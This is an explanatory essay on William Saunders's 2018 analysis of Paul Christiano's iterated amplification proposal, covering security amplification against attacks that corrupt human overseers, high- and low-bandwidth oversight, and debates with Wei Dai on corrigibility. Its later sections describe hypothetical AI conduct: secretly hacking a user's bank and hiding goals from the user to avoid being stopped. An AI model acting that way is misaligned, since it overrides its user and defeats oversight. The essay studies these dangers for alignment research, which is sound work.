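# William Saunders's 2018 analysis of iterated amplification: its claims and its two kinds of overseer

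## 2016 to early 2018: Christiano's proposal and the danger of a corrupted overseer

Iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a plan for training AI systems that stay helpful to their users as they grow more capable than those users. Paul Christiano proposed it and set out most of it in blog essays between 2016 and 2018. He has a doctorate in learning theory. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he was at the Alignment Research Center and had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

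On 17 April 2018 William Saunders, who had taken part in the discussions around those essays, published *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders 2018). He wanted to clarify what the plan promised and what its human supervisor was supposed to do. Christiano's writing contained two different answers to the second question. The difference goes back to a danger that Christiano took up in the autumn of 2016, that some input might corrupt the supervisor.

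### How the training works

Christiano was looking for a way to train models beyond human ability while keeping most of the safety of imitation. A model trained to imitate people is fairly safe but only about as able as they are. Rewarding a model for results may make it far more able, but the reward only approximates what people want, and a strong optimiser will exploit the difference.

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) looked to delegation, using the example of a question-answering system that does not know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with access to the system asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system can answer each small question but not the large one. In amplification, an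 overseer splits up a problem, gives the parts to many copies of an assistant and combines the answers. The group can do more than the assistant alone, although it is slower and uses more resources.

In the distillation step, the developer trains a new model to give the slow group's answers quickly. In the next round, the overseer directs many copies of that model, and this stronger group supplies the training data for its successor. If H is the overseer and A the current model, each round replaces A with Distill(Amplify(H, A)). The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by a similar loop. It searched ahead with the help of a neural network, trained the network to predict the result of the search, and searched again. Its amplifying step is a fixed algorithm, whereas in Christiano's plan a human directs that step and decides how to divide each task, a skill known as task decomposition.

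In January 2016 Christiano had described an idealised limit of this process. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another, and so on down an endless tree. Christiano named the tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but in *Capability amplification* he argued that repeated amplification converges, under fairly mild assumptions, on something very similar to HCH, so the training cannot produce a system that does tasks the whole tree could not do.

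Christiano used "aligned" narrowly, to mean that a system is "trying to do what we want it to do", as he put it in the discussion under a post by Wei Dai (2018), *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* An aligned system could therefore try to do what we want and still fail. In the comments on his own *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) wrote that if a secure human in the AI's place would run into the same trouble, it was outside the problem he was trying to solve. He still wanted the aligned system to be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as the unaligned system it would replace.

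"Corrigible" is harder to define. Wei Dai described it as "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control", and Christiano admitted in reply that he had no simple definition. For the argument about attacks, he needed only a working definition, in which a corrigible agent cooperates with whoever it is talking to, which includes being honest and volunteering useful information.

The argument for safety is inductive. If the overseer is well-meaning and each copy behaves as the overseer would, the group of copies should be well-meaning, and so should a model that faithfully reproduces the group. But anything that goes wrong in one round carries over to the next.

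### Why more copies do not stop an attack

Delegation increases the chance of failure. Suppose a group relies on ten agents, each with a 1% chance of turning against the project, and one such agent is enough to spoil the result. The group then fails almost 10% of the time, and further rounds of amplification raise that rate.

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in October 2016 to reduce random failures of this kind. Three agents talk to each other, each proposes an action, and all three mark the proposals they approve of. The group then takes one of the most approved actions. If a single agent fails with small probability ε, the probability that two or more of the three fail together is about 3ε², or 3 in 10,000 for a 1% failure rate. When only one fails, the other two must recognise a good proposal more often than chance, and the failed agent must not be much cleverer than they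 are. Christiano used himself as an example. He might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in a million, and he thought an ensemble of copies could reduce that to one day in a billion.

The arithmetic assumes that the copies' lapses are independent. An attack, in Christiano's sense, is a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, and it works on every copy for the same reason. If a clever argument persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the project, it will persuade all ten copies who read it, so a vote among them will not prevent the sabotage. An attack could also be a threat, or a trick that exploits a bug in the interface. Distillation does not help, since a model that imitates a person well will fail on the same inputs as the person. Training may even lead to such inputs, because a process that pushes hard for human approval is likely to end up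 where human approval is least reasonable.

### The complexity argument

Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. Christiano posed it on 26 October 2016. He gave it a more quantitative form in *Universality and Security Amplification*. That essay must have been in circulation by 10 April 2018, when another post linked to Wei Dai's reply to it.

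The argument assumes that one can measure the complexity k of a query. The group answers a complex query by breaking it into less complex pieces until it reaches indivisible, foundational questions of complexity k⁰. The argument also requires kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack on one individual, to be greater than k⁰, so that every indivisible question is harmless. When the group receives a query of complexity kᴬ or more, its members break it down until everything that any of them reads is below kᴬ and therefore too simple to be an attack. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. A group made of such groups has a higher threshold still. Christiano hoped to continue until no feasible input was complex enough to do harm.

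Complexity here is a matter of rarity and has little to do with length. Imagine that the overseer picks queries at random by a mixture of methods, none of them malicious: typing random characters, say, or thinking of an event in their own life. Half the time the overseer uses one particular method, which is to generate a random query, start answering it, and take one of the subquestions that come up. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this whole process produces the query Q. Then

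k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, k counts how many bits of selection it takes to arrive at Q.

The half share for subquestions is what lets the argument go through. Say each query splits into N subquestions, Q′ is one of the pieces of Q, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the queries that would give rise to Q′. The process reaches Q′ whenever it uses the subquestion method (probability ½), draws one of those parents, and picks Q′ from among the N pieces (probability 1/N). Other methods may produce Q′ as well, so

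µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The subquestion Q′ is sure to be simpler than Q if Q makes up no more than 1/(2N) of the parents' combined probability. This means a person who sees only Q′ must have little chance of guessing which query it came from. With N = 16, the limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must omit about 5 bits of information about its parent.

A query with complexity k = 40 has probability 2⁻⁴⁰. If 64 equally likely parents lead to the same subquestion, the formula gives it a probability above 64 × 2⁻⁴⁰ / 32 = 2⁻³⁹, so its complexity is below 39 and the division has made progress. With only eight such parents, the formula guarantees only a complexity below 42, which doesn't establish progress. Christiano's example of a subquestion with many parents was "when did [a] happen?", which might come up in asking whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it followed from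 the Spanish flu.

Christiano said he did not think he had found the right definition. He suspected that a better one would need a guarantee that even a small set of subquestions leads back to many different parents. The derivation describes what a safe way of dividing questions would have to look like, but Christiano did not show whether real questions divide that way.

### How easily can a person be attacked?

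The proposal also depends on kᴬ, the simplest attack on an unaided human. Christiano imagined a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher briefed by colleagues on every known danger, and he estimated how thoroughly one could test such a person. One person writing a test query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Testers who look for weak spots should find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so Christiano thought it would be easy to check whether 100 million random queries contained an attack.

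He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but did not know where between them attacks would begin. On the scale of k, those figures are roughly 27 bits and 100 bits. Both were intuitions about a search he had only sketched. Saunders later used the same two numbers to work out how little an overseer might be allowed to see.

### Passing on what nobody has read

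To keep each person below the danger level, the group needs a way to work on a text that no member reads in full. Christiano's procedure for this is meta-execution. Its basic unit is a message, made up of some text and pointers to other messages or to agents. An agent who receives a message sees the text and a marker for each pointer, such as [purple], but not what the pointer leads to. The agent can open the pointer and read what is there, or send it unopened to another agent in a new message, such as "sort the list [purple]". The other agent might reply "the sorted version is [black]", and the first agent can then use [black] in a further question without having looked at any item on the list. Large objects become trees of such messages. Every look and every message uses one unit of a computational budget, so the work has to end.

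Suppose an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, the agent receives a sentence containing that phrase only as "the sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer. A separate copy of the agent has looked at each word and can answer questions about it, and other copies use pointers to build a description of what the sentence asserts. An attacker can no longer just write the phrase, but has to create a situation where the group is likely to assemble it for one of its members, even though the members may choose their wording partly at random to prevent this.

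Misleading arguments are a harder case because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is good. Christiano suggested judging it in the abstract, by asking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without unpacking all three. He saw that this might fail if an argument could convince its reader, then someone reviewing the reader's reasoning, then the reviewer of that review, and so on without end. The system would then be no safer than such an argument is hard to find, however many reviews were added. He could not construct a plausible example and was unsure whether an argument that passed every review should count as an attack.

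In a later addition to the 2016 essay, Christiano wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution "on its own can't work". Eric Langlois raised a different problem in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, where Christiano had offered $10,000 in March 2018 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Langlois argued that a group flexible enough to answer general questions could probably carry out any computation. A hostile input might then work like a program that the group runs to the end, even though no member does anything wrong. Saunders added that members who each see very little may also find it harder to notice this happening. Christiano awarded Langlois's comment $3,000 of the prize money. The comment bears on a weakness in the complexity argument, which concerns protecting the individual members and has to assume that a group of corrigible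 members is itself corrigible. Christiano had listed that assumption among the things still to be argued for.

### The impoverished overseer

People do some tasks worse when the work is divided into small pieces. For example, a group whose members each see only a word or two will translate a sentence worse than one person who reads all of it. Christiano proposed dividing tasks anyway and accepting the worse performance. He wrote that this in effect replaces the human with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

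Christiano wanted to know whether enough copies of this restricted overseer could still reason their way to anything, given time. They would lack much knowledge, but they might learn to get it from reference works or human experts while weighing the risk of each source. If they could reason this way, the permitted questions would form a core for reasoning. A giant lookup table of a person's answers to all of them, consulted often enough, would then produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Some such core must exist if humans can reason without limit at all, since it could include every question a person is able to articulate in a lifetime. Christiano thought that finding a small core would take a better understanding of intelligence, and he considered this the most likely way for the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to prove useful. If amplification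 worked well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would rest on an explicit core that people understood, and otherwise he expected a messy core learned from humans.

### Two overseers in one body of work

This lookup-table overseer is very different from Hugh and from the overseer in *Capability amplification* (2 October 2016), which defines H as a human working for one day. The hard case in that essay is a group that has to write a textbook on general relativity, although no member knows calculus and each has only a day. The worry is whether understanding can be spread across many people, and nothing stops any of them from reading whatever they like. Pointers appear in an appendix as a way to pass messages too large to write out. Not reading became a protection only in the essay on security amplification, 24 days later.

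Christiano added notes to the older essays but did not change how they described the overseer, and newer introductions described it the same way. An overview of the plan available by March 2018 has a human directing copies of a personal assistant, one to schedule meetings and another to order lunch, and sets no limit on what the human may see. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) of MIRI worked from that overview and an earlier design called ALBA when he drafted *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* on 16 March. His test case assumed copies that run for at most a day. He complained that he could find no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the whole scheme worked, and that Christiano's answer to one objection seemed to make other difficulties worse. How much the overseer reads is plausibly one of those variables, because an overseer who reads more can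 divide tasks more easily but is also easier to corrupt.

The dates are easy to get wrong because the AI Alignment Forum republished many of the essays as a single series in late 2018 and early 2019. In that series, the human who works for a day and the overseer who is not allowed to look can seem to be parts of one design. When Saunders distinguished them in April 2018 as the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers, he had only the scattered original essays and the arguments in the comments beneath them.

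## April 2018: what Saunders said the approach claims, and his two kinds of overseer

Saunders had worked on human oversight of AI before he wrote about Christiano's plan. He was a fellow at MIRI in 2016, according to *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020). In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a learning agent play Atari games and block its catastrophic moves, and trained a second model to take over the blocking. In the April 2018 post, Saunders warned that he was piecing together Christiano's views from blog posts and comment threads and might have them wrong.

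### A limited claim

Saunders thought the phrase "approach to AI alignment" misled people, because it can sound like a recipe for a superintelligence that safely solves every problem. In Saunders's rough summary, Christiano claimed only that the approach would produce an agent as capable as some known unaligned machine learning algorithm. For more detail, Saunders referred readers to Christiano's *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), published ten days earlier.

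He then listed five things that Christiano did not promise. One is that the agent can directly solve every problem a human can. For example, it might translate badly and have to consult a human translator. The standard of comparison is the unaligned algorithm, so finding a task that people do better does not refute the plan.

The agent may also misunderstand its user's commands or values. If an assistant buys apples because it wrongly thinks its user wants them, it still counts as aligned in Christiano's sense, since it is trying to do what the user wants. Christiano also did not promise that the agent would never take a catastrophic action. A mistake can do as much damage as a hostile act, so a developer who carried out the whole plan would still need other safeguards.

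Saunders also notes that Christiano did not claim the agent could safely design successors or improve itself. An aligned agent trying to build a better one faces the same problem its designers did, and can fail despite good intentions. The agent would also be no more capable than an unaligned competitor. If the approach succeeded, a careful developer could keep up with a reckless one but would not gain a lead, so it could not count on having time to deal with the other four gaps.

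*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, published in July 2018, returns to these limits, opening with goals and "non-goals". Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views.

### What each overseer may read

Saunders's high-bandwidth overseer is a human who has between 15 minutes and a day to process an input. They may read as much of the input as time allows, accept any request in ordinary language, and look at the results of the tasks they delegate. The main requirement is that they try to be helpful.

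The difficulty is in dividing up the work. Saunders asks whether someone could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who do not understand the material and have only 15 minutes each with the book. They may open it at any page, but nobody has time to learn the subject. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes it as a strong assumption that humans can always break a task into slightly easier ones.

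The low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set. The rule applies to the original question and to every answer to a subquestion. The overseer has to pass on anything else unread, using pointers as in meta-execution.

Multiplication illustrates the difference. To compute 384 × 19, Evans and colleagues add 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and split those products again until only very simple ones remain. A low-bandwidth overseer with 10⁸ permitted inputs could read any problem of that size whole. Evans and colleagues also mention 79332 × 2927. There are 810 million ways to pair a five-digit number with a four-digit one, too many for the permitted set. The low-bandwidth overseer would have to handle some of the digits through pointers, while a high-bandwidth overseer would read the whole problem directly.

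### How small is the permitted set?

Saunders converted Christiano's safe and unsafe sizes for a set of possible inputs, 10⁸ and 10³⁰, into lengths of text and sizes of image. Picking one input from a set of 10⁸ takes 26.6 bits, and picking one from a set of 10³⁰ takes 99.7 bits. Dividing these figures by the number of bits in each pixel, letter or word gives the size of input that each set allows.

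| Kind of input | Bits per unit | Saunders's range | Recalculated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit greyscale pixels | 4 | 6 to 24 | 6 to 24 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 21 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 11.8 | 10 to 38 | 2 to 8 |

The pixel figures follow from powers of 16, because a four-bit pixel has 16 possible shades. Six pixels can make about 17 million images, while seven can make 268 million, which is over the limit of 100 million. Similarly, 24 is the largest number of pixels that keeps the count within 10³⁰.

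Saunders's range for ordinary English is too high, because it assumes that a word carries only about 2.6 bits. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated 11.82 bits per word from word frequencies, then divided by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per *letter*. Saunders seems to have used this per-letter figure for a whole word. Shannon also found that patterns across longer stretches of text reduce the information to about one bit per letter, which would allow roughly 6 to 22 words. But that estimate depends on up to 100 letters of context, which a low-bandwidth overseer would not have.

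The error makes the overseer seem less restricted than it is. Rohin Shah (2018), summarising the post in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, described overseers who look at "a sentence or two of text". At the size Christiano thought safe, "two words of typical English" would be more accurate.

Even the corrected lengths are only a rough guide, because Christiano's figures refer to queries drawn at random according to their probability, not to arbitrary strings. At most 10⁸ queries can each have a probability of one in 10⁸ or more, so a cut-off at that level produces a finite set, as Saunders assumed. That set might include a common twelve-word question and exclude most strings of six random letters.

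Testing random draws from a set is also weaker than checking every member. A query with a probability of one in 10⁸ has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 10⁸ draws. To rule out attacks on the whole set, a developer would need to list its members or draw many more samples.

### The lookup table

Christiano still described a human in the low-bandwidth role, and Saunders thought this might confuse people. If the set of inputs is finite, a developer could record the human's response to each one and replace the human with the resulting lookup table. The group would behave as before, as long as the human's response depends only on the current input. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

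At 30 seconds per entry, filling in a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 833,000 hours, or a year's work for 417 people at 2,000 hours each. A table with 10³⁰ entries would take more than 10²⁴ working years, so it is only a thought experiment, and a developer would have to train a model on a sample of the entries.

In principle, a table could replace a high-bandwidth overseer too, since only so many different texts are short enough to read in a day, but it would be unimaginably large. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads 3,750 words in 15 minutes, which is about 17,000 bits at Shannon's rate of one bit per letter. Each entry in that table could hold a response to a whole chapter or argument. Entries in the small table respond to only a few words, so the group's understanding of anything longer has to come from how the entries are combined. Saunders's argument is useful because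 people can easily picture a thoughtful person in the low-bandwidth role and credit the system with abilities that the person would have no chance to use.

### Problems to solve before training

With a high-bandwidth overseer, a developer can put off some hard questions until they come up. The assistants might summarize the factors that bear on a decision for a very competent human, who might decide well enough without a theory of how to decide. A low-bandwidth overseer cannot read the summary, so Saunders thought that the low-bandwidth version "more clearly" required the developer to solve several problems before using IDA.

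The developer has to find a capable and corrigible way to divide tasks into very small pieces. A capable method can complete enough tasks, if necessary with outside help such as the human translator. Corrigibility is a separate requirement because a group could be very good at completing tasks while pursuing a mistaken idea of what its user values.

To tell whether a given division of tasks is corrigible, the developer also needs a clearer definition of corrigibility than anyone had in April 2018. Perhaps no satisfactory definition existed. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano had listed several ways his plan might fail, including that corrigibility might be incoherent, be too hard to learn, or not survive amplification.

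The last problem is metaphilosophy, which here means a method for settling philosophical questions. A group that performs well-defined tasks reliably may still give bad answers to unsettled philosophical questions, such as which decision theory, or account of rational choice, is correct. Saunders thought the developer would need an explicit method that the lookup tables could carry out together. For decision theory, the method might consist of criteria for a good theory, a space of candidate theories to search, and a starting probability for each candidate. He compared this to designing an algorithm too large for anyone to run directly, which would output the results MIRI was seeking in its research on highly reliable agents. Christiano also expected a core for reasoning to look more like a solution to metaphilosophy than a finished answer about decision theory.

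### Evidence for one version or the other

Saunders sorted the arguments about IDA by the version they supported, but did not say how much weight each deserved. Several favoured high bandwidth oversight. Its overseers think like people, so the system would bring common sense about human motives to its work and might produce solutions that humans can understand, with fewer strange surprises. He thought some version of it could be built already. It also replaces philosophical problems with machine learning problems, though difficult ones. Evidence that people can solve hard problems by dividing them up would support it further. The research organisation Ought planned to test this, but its *Progress update* (2018) in July reported only informal experiments with single users.

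Against all this stands the security problem, since one corrupted overseer can pass the attack on to others.

The case for the low-bandwidth overseer relied much more on the judgement of Christiano, who thought it could work and had discussed how to handle some of the difficulties. He also claimed that it would scale with any distillation algorithm as capabilities increased, which matters for a plan meant to keep pace with unaligned systems. Saunders added that a method for finding the right decision theory might be easier to specify than the theory itself.

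His main objection was that the system would no longer learn from humans how to reason. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the system would learn from that. It would lose whatever people can do only when they see a whole task. Shah called the post excellent. He also found it much less clear that such a restricted overseer could reach high levels of capability.

Saunders warned against mixing the two cases. Someone might picture the high-bandwidth version, find it understandable and plausible, and notice that it avoids some hard philosophical problems. If they then count Christiano's confidence as further evidence, they become overconfident, because Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was more likely to work. The warning is sound for judging whether a whole plan will succeed. But Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth version is also evidence that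 the high-bandwidth version would be capable enough, though not that it would be secure. High-bandwidth overseers could solve any problem that a group of low-bandwidth overseers can solve by following the same procedure.

Saunders's distinction is also easy to confuse with Christiano's, which is between an explicit core for reasoning and a messy one learned from humans. Christiano considered the two cores about equally likely. His distinction concerns whether anyone understands why the small questions and answers add up to good reasoning, whereas Saunders's concerns how much an overseer may read. A messy core can still be low-bandwidth, because people can answer the permitted questions as they see fit and a model can learn their answers without anyone having a theory of why they work.

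Christiano could therefore favour low bandwidth, as Saunders believed he did, and still be evenly split between an explicit and a messy core. But the split weakens Saunders's objection that low bandwidth means working out explicit reasoning first. The objection fits an explicit core well, whereas a system with a messy core would still learn from human judgement, though only about very small questions. The demand for explicit metaphilosophy is also harder to justify if the answers come from people whose methods nobody has spelled out, although someone would still have to show that those answers combine into sound philosophy.

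### More nervous, still somewhat optimistic

Saunders ended up "more nervous" about whether the approach would work, because of the complications low bandwidth brings. He was still somewhat optimistic that further research would either make success look more likely or explain why the approach would fail. He also expected the research to produce ideas that could help with other designs for aligned AI.

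One of Saunders's three reasons to keep working on high bandwidth oversight anyway was that researchers might solve the security problem some other way. Christiano thought it might be possible to train the final distilled model to behave acceptably even on the worst inputs, although its overseer was open to attack.

Saunders also expected the work to help with low bandwidth oversight. He wrote that if high bandwidth oversight succeeds, it might be possible to break its subtasks down further until they are small enough for a low-bandwidth overseer, and that if it fails, "then so will low bandwidth oversight". The second claim holds for capability, since restricting what overseers read cannot help a cooperative group solve a problem it could not solve with free access, but it does not hold for security. A misleading argument might corrupt high-bandwidth overseers without defeating low bandwidth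 oversight, because no low-bandwidth overseer ever reads it. An experiment in which people fail to divide up a hard problem would therefore count against both versions, while one in which an attacker corrupts the group would count only against high bandwidth.

His remaining reason was that high-bandwidth oversight might serve as a medium-term solution, or as a fallback if no better method was ready in time. Developers would have to limit it to certain tasks and a set period, using it to gain time to prepare an approach that could scale safely. They would also need a way to tell how far they could take it before it failed.

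## March to June 2018: the exchanges with Wei Dai on tacit knowledge, corrigibility and correcting errors

In March 2018, Christiano's offer of money in *Prize for probable problems* led critics to examine amplification in detail. By 10 April, Wei Dai had published *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, and Saunders, Christiano and others argued in the comments about how much a restricted overseer could know. Saunders's post grew partly out of this discussion, which continued for weeks after he wrote it.

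Saunders pointed out that people could easily imagine humans thinking for a day with unrestricted input, and so miss the hard philosophical work the plan required. Wei Dai thought this was partly because Christiano had first described the plan that way. In March 2016, Wei Dai had told Christiano that he pictured the first agent as an uploaded human with one day to think, and Christiano had not objected. Wei Dai wished Christiano had since published a warning in big letters: "Throw out all your old intuitions!"

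### What a translator cannot explain

Wei Dai started from Christiano's example of translation. Much of a translator's skill may be stored the way a neural network stores what it has learned, in connections that nobody can read. Translators can use that skill only on the kind of input they learned from, which is whole sentences in context, so they lose much of it if they see one word at a time.

He suspected that being helpful works the same way. To be corrigible, he said, he builds a model of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses it to work out what a request means, then looks for an action that balances the request, the user's values and, above all, the user's control. He could not explain how he did most of this. An overseer who sees only small pieces would take requests too literally and might not notice, since people with a shallow grasp of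 a language often miss that a sentence has two meanings.

Christiano had suggested that a restricted system could make up for lost knowledge by learning from texts and human experts. Wei Dai doubted this would help. He argued that if the restricted agents contribute little beyond following literal instructions, a developer might as well train a model on those sources directly. The human experts would also be open to attack, because they would risk being corrupted if shown large pieces, and the knowledge would be lost again if they saw only small ones. He concluded that corrigibility "can't be learned safely", at least not in any way that was clear to him.

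Wei Dai later added a note to his post saying that he had not used "corrigibility" quite as Christiano did. He had assumed that a corrigible agent must understand its user nearly as well as a person would, because Christiano's list of corrigible behaviour included helping users to clarify their preferences. Christiano had meant only that the agent helps as well as it can. Christiano accepted that his essay was unclear, and called Wei Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection. He hoped for a core for reasoning that never works against the user and gets better at understanding people through amplification, but he did not expect to find one that understood them well from the start.

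Wei Dai's dilemma remains after the correction, but it is now mainly about competence. A well-meaning agent that cannot model its user must either refuse most requests or get many of them wrong. Wei Dai thought such an agent would be substantially more dangerous than a typical human assistant. Christiano was not convinced, because understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is. He also saw no clear reason why the system would still be worse than people at modelling others once it reached human level in general.

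### The AI that hacks a bank

Saunders tried to clear up the confusion by distinguishing two kinds of corrigibility. A system has "intent corrigibility" if it never deliberately tries to produce bad outcomes. It has "consequence corrigibility" if it is competent enough for its actions to leave the user in control. He thought IDA had to guarantee good intent even in the worst case, but needed to deliver good consequences only on average. Overseers who see more would be more competent but might not keep good intent, while overseers limited to a few queries might keep it but be incompetent. He did not know whether any level of access in between would give enough of both.

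Wei Dai asked how this applied to an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into its user's bank, not knowing that the user would consider this wrong. Saunders called it a failure of intent, because the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and optimised that model "too hard", when it should have known that rough models are unreliable and asked for clarification. His example of a failure of consequences was a user who doesn't mind the hacking but wants to stay out of jail. The AI underestimates the police, and the user ends up in jail with no control over anything.

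Christiano saw the original case as incompetence. He thought a competent agent would avoid the mistake, and that the mistake would not ruin the plan. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack *because* it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of keeping people informed. He wanted to rule out that behaviour reliably and then make the system competent enough to reach a "basin of attraction", a range of behaviour from which the user's corrections lead towards good outcomes. On this view, someone who discovers the hack cannot tell whether it shows incompetence or incorrigibility without knowing what reasoning led the AI to keep it secret.

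### A bad way to ask what the user wants

Christiano's essay on security amplification included an example of a group that divides a task incorrigibly. The group first asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Suppose the answer to the first question is a set of values V that is close to the truth but not quite right. The members looking for the best behaviour may realise that the user would stop them if they revealed what they were pursuing. Being stopped would be bad according to V, so the best plan according to V may include hiding their goal from the user.

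Saunders wondered whether the danger arose only when the members choosing the behaviour had a better model of the user than the members who had worked out V, the group's best guess about the user's values. Christiano replied that asking which behaviour was best was unsafe even with a very good model and only mild optimisation. He suggested the group instead ask what it should do given that V is its best guess. The group would then have a reason to check with the user, because V is still a guess about what that person values.

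The members must also watch for bad steps along the way, such as preventing a "meddlesome human" from stopping them. Christiano applied this even to making toast. The group should look for each method's possible drawbacks while devising it, instead of asking for the fastest method.

Working so carefully probably takes a larger tree of humans to reach the same performance, though Christiano hoped it would add little to the computation needed to run the trained model. Wei Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had misunderstood the example. Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. This is a particular problem for the low-bandwidth version, because its developer has to decide the overseer's instructions in advance.

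### Human transistors

Saunders thought preparation could make up for some of what a restricted overseer cannot see. Developers could spend a long time training people in AI safety, write a manual on how small questions can mislead, and test the overseers with hostile queries. Wei Dai replied that this looked as hard as writing an algorithm to model people and detect errors in its own model. He described overseers who cannot use their natural understanding of people as "human transistors" who carry out a calculation mechanically, and asked why a developer would not just program a computer to do it.

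Christiano answered that a developer may know an algorithm that works but is exponentially slow, and IDA could train a fast model to approximate it. He added that people have much more expressive power than hand-written code, even when they see only small inputs. He considered the gain in speed more important, but Wei Dai noted that it does not require a person, since the slow algorithm could itself serve as the overseer. The case for using a person therefore depends on expressive power. Christiano agreed that when the algorithm is the overseer, any other way of approximating it would do if it could compete with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by rewarding results. He knew of no other method that could.

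Saunders argued that instructing a person in ordinary language is much easier than writing a formal algorithm, though the result is harder to verify. In a world without dictionaries, for instance, preparing someone to suggest possible meanings for a word would take far less work than compiling a dictionary. Wei Dai objected that dictionaries do exist. Christiano answered that people could also suggest meanings for grammatical phrases of up to ten words.

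### Dividing up a sentence

Wei Dai asked for a full example and supplied a sentence with a subtle ambiguity: "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still for more than ..." Read literally, it is about only some of the undisciplined children, but it can also suggest that the undisciplined children in general tended to be restless.

In Christiano's procedure, the group tries every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, it asks what each part might mean, how plausible each meaning is, and what each pair of meanings would mean when combined. If the cut comes before "couldn't", the left part refers to certain children and the right part describes whoever its subject is. Combined, they mean that those children could not sit still. The group passes these meanings around as pointers. To compare readings, members consider what would follow from each one, how else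 a speaker might have put it, and how likely anyone is to want to say it.

The sentence has 20 words and so 19 places to cut. If the group divides every part in the same way down to single words, and never reuses an answer, it asks 3¹⁹ (about 1.2 billion) questions about meaning. Storing the answers would greatly reduce that number, because the sentence contains only 210 runs of consecutive words. Distillation is also meant to save work, by training a model to answer questions about short phrases directly.

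Christiano's sketch produced only the literal reading. He thought that finding the other reading might require searching a very large database for similar uses, or searching nearby meanings that people might confuse with the literal one. Wei Dai had noticed the ambiguity just by reading the sentence. The example gives a plausible way to divide up the grammatical analysis, but the part that depends on a reader's feel for the language is left to a search that nobody had carried out.

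Wei Dai also worried that this approach to translation depends on linguistics. Machine learning systems of the time could learn to translate, but as far as he knew they could not learn to apply linguistics well enough to translate equally well that way. An amplified system might then fall behind its competitors because the intermediate skills are harder to learn than the final one. Christiano acknowledged this as a general restriction on iterated amplification.

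### Tracing a wrong translation

Wei Dai asked what the equivalent of gradient descent was for a tree of people answering small questions. If a customer sends back a bad translation, gradient descent lets a neural network learn from it by working out how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusting them all slightly.

Saunders suggested running several versions of a question with different approaches, and keeping a store of background knowledge that the group updates after feedback. Wei Dai replied that different versions do not help if they all rely on the same mistaken idea from linguistics, and that the group also has to find out which piece of knowledge caused the error. Saunders thought developers could design the tree so that someone could start from a wrong word, find the member who produced it, and check that member's inputs.

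Wei Dai's counterexample was a sentence with two possible meanings that had to be translated into a language that forces the translator to choose one. One large branch of the tree estimates how likely meaning A is in context, and another estimates how likely meaning B is. If the group chooses wrongly, the error could be anywhere in either branch. A programmer debugging translation software can look at an intermediate result and sense that it is wrong, but group members who see only fragments cannot, and Wei Dai saw no way for the group to debug itself.

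Saunders then proposed working backwards from the corrected translation. The overseer asks how the answer to each subquestion would have to change to improve the result, and repeats this down the tree. Someone who understands a step might correct it better than gradient descent could. Wei Dai asked what would happen if the step itself was at fault, or if several different changes would each repair the result. Saunders answered that the group could store its methods as editable knowledge and adjust all the inputs a little, as gradient descent does. The backward pass would visit each step once, so it would take about as much computation as producing the original answer. He conceded that trying combinations of changes could make the computation exponential. Even a single pass takes a lot of computation, since the full tree is already exponentially large.

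Christiano did not expect to use any such mechanism. When something went wrong, he would add it to a database of experience and trust the process that makes decisions from that database. He wanted the system to make fewer errors than a reinforcement learning agent would, given unlimited computing power, so that it would not need to correct them in the same way.

Wei Dai asked what would happen if the overseers lacked a concept such as implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. The system would have to invent the concept, and if it could do that, it could presumably do science in general. Then no particular task could count against the plan, because its defenders could always reply that the system would invent whatever it needed. Christiano answered that a reinforcement learning agent succeeds without doing scientific research, and that IDA should use the same mechanism.

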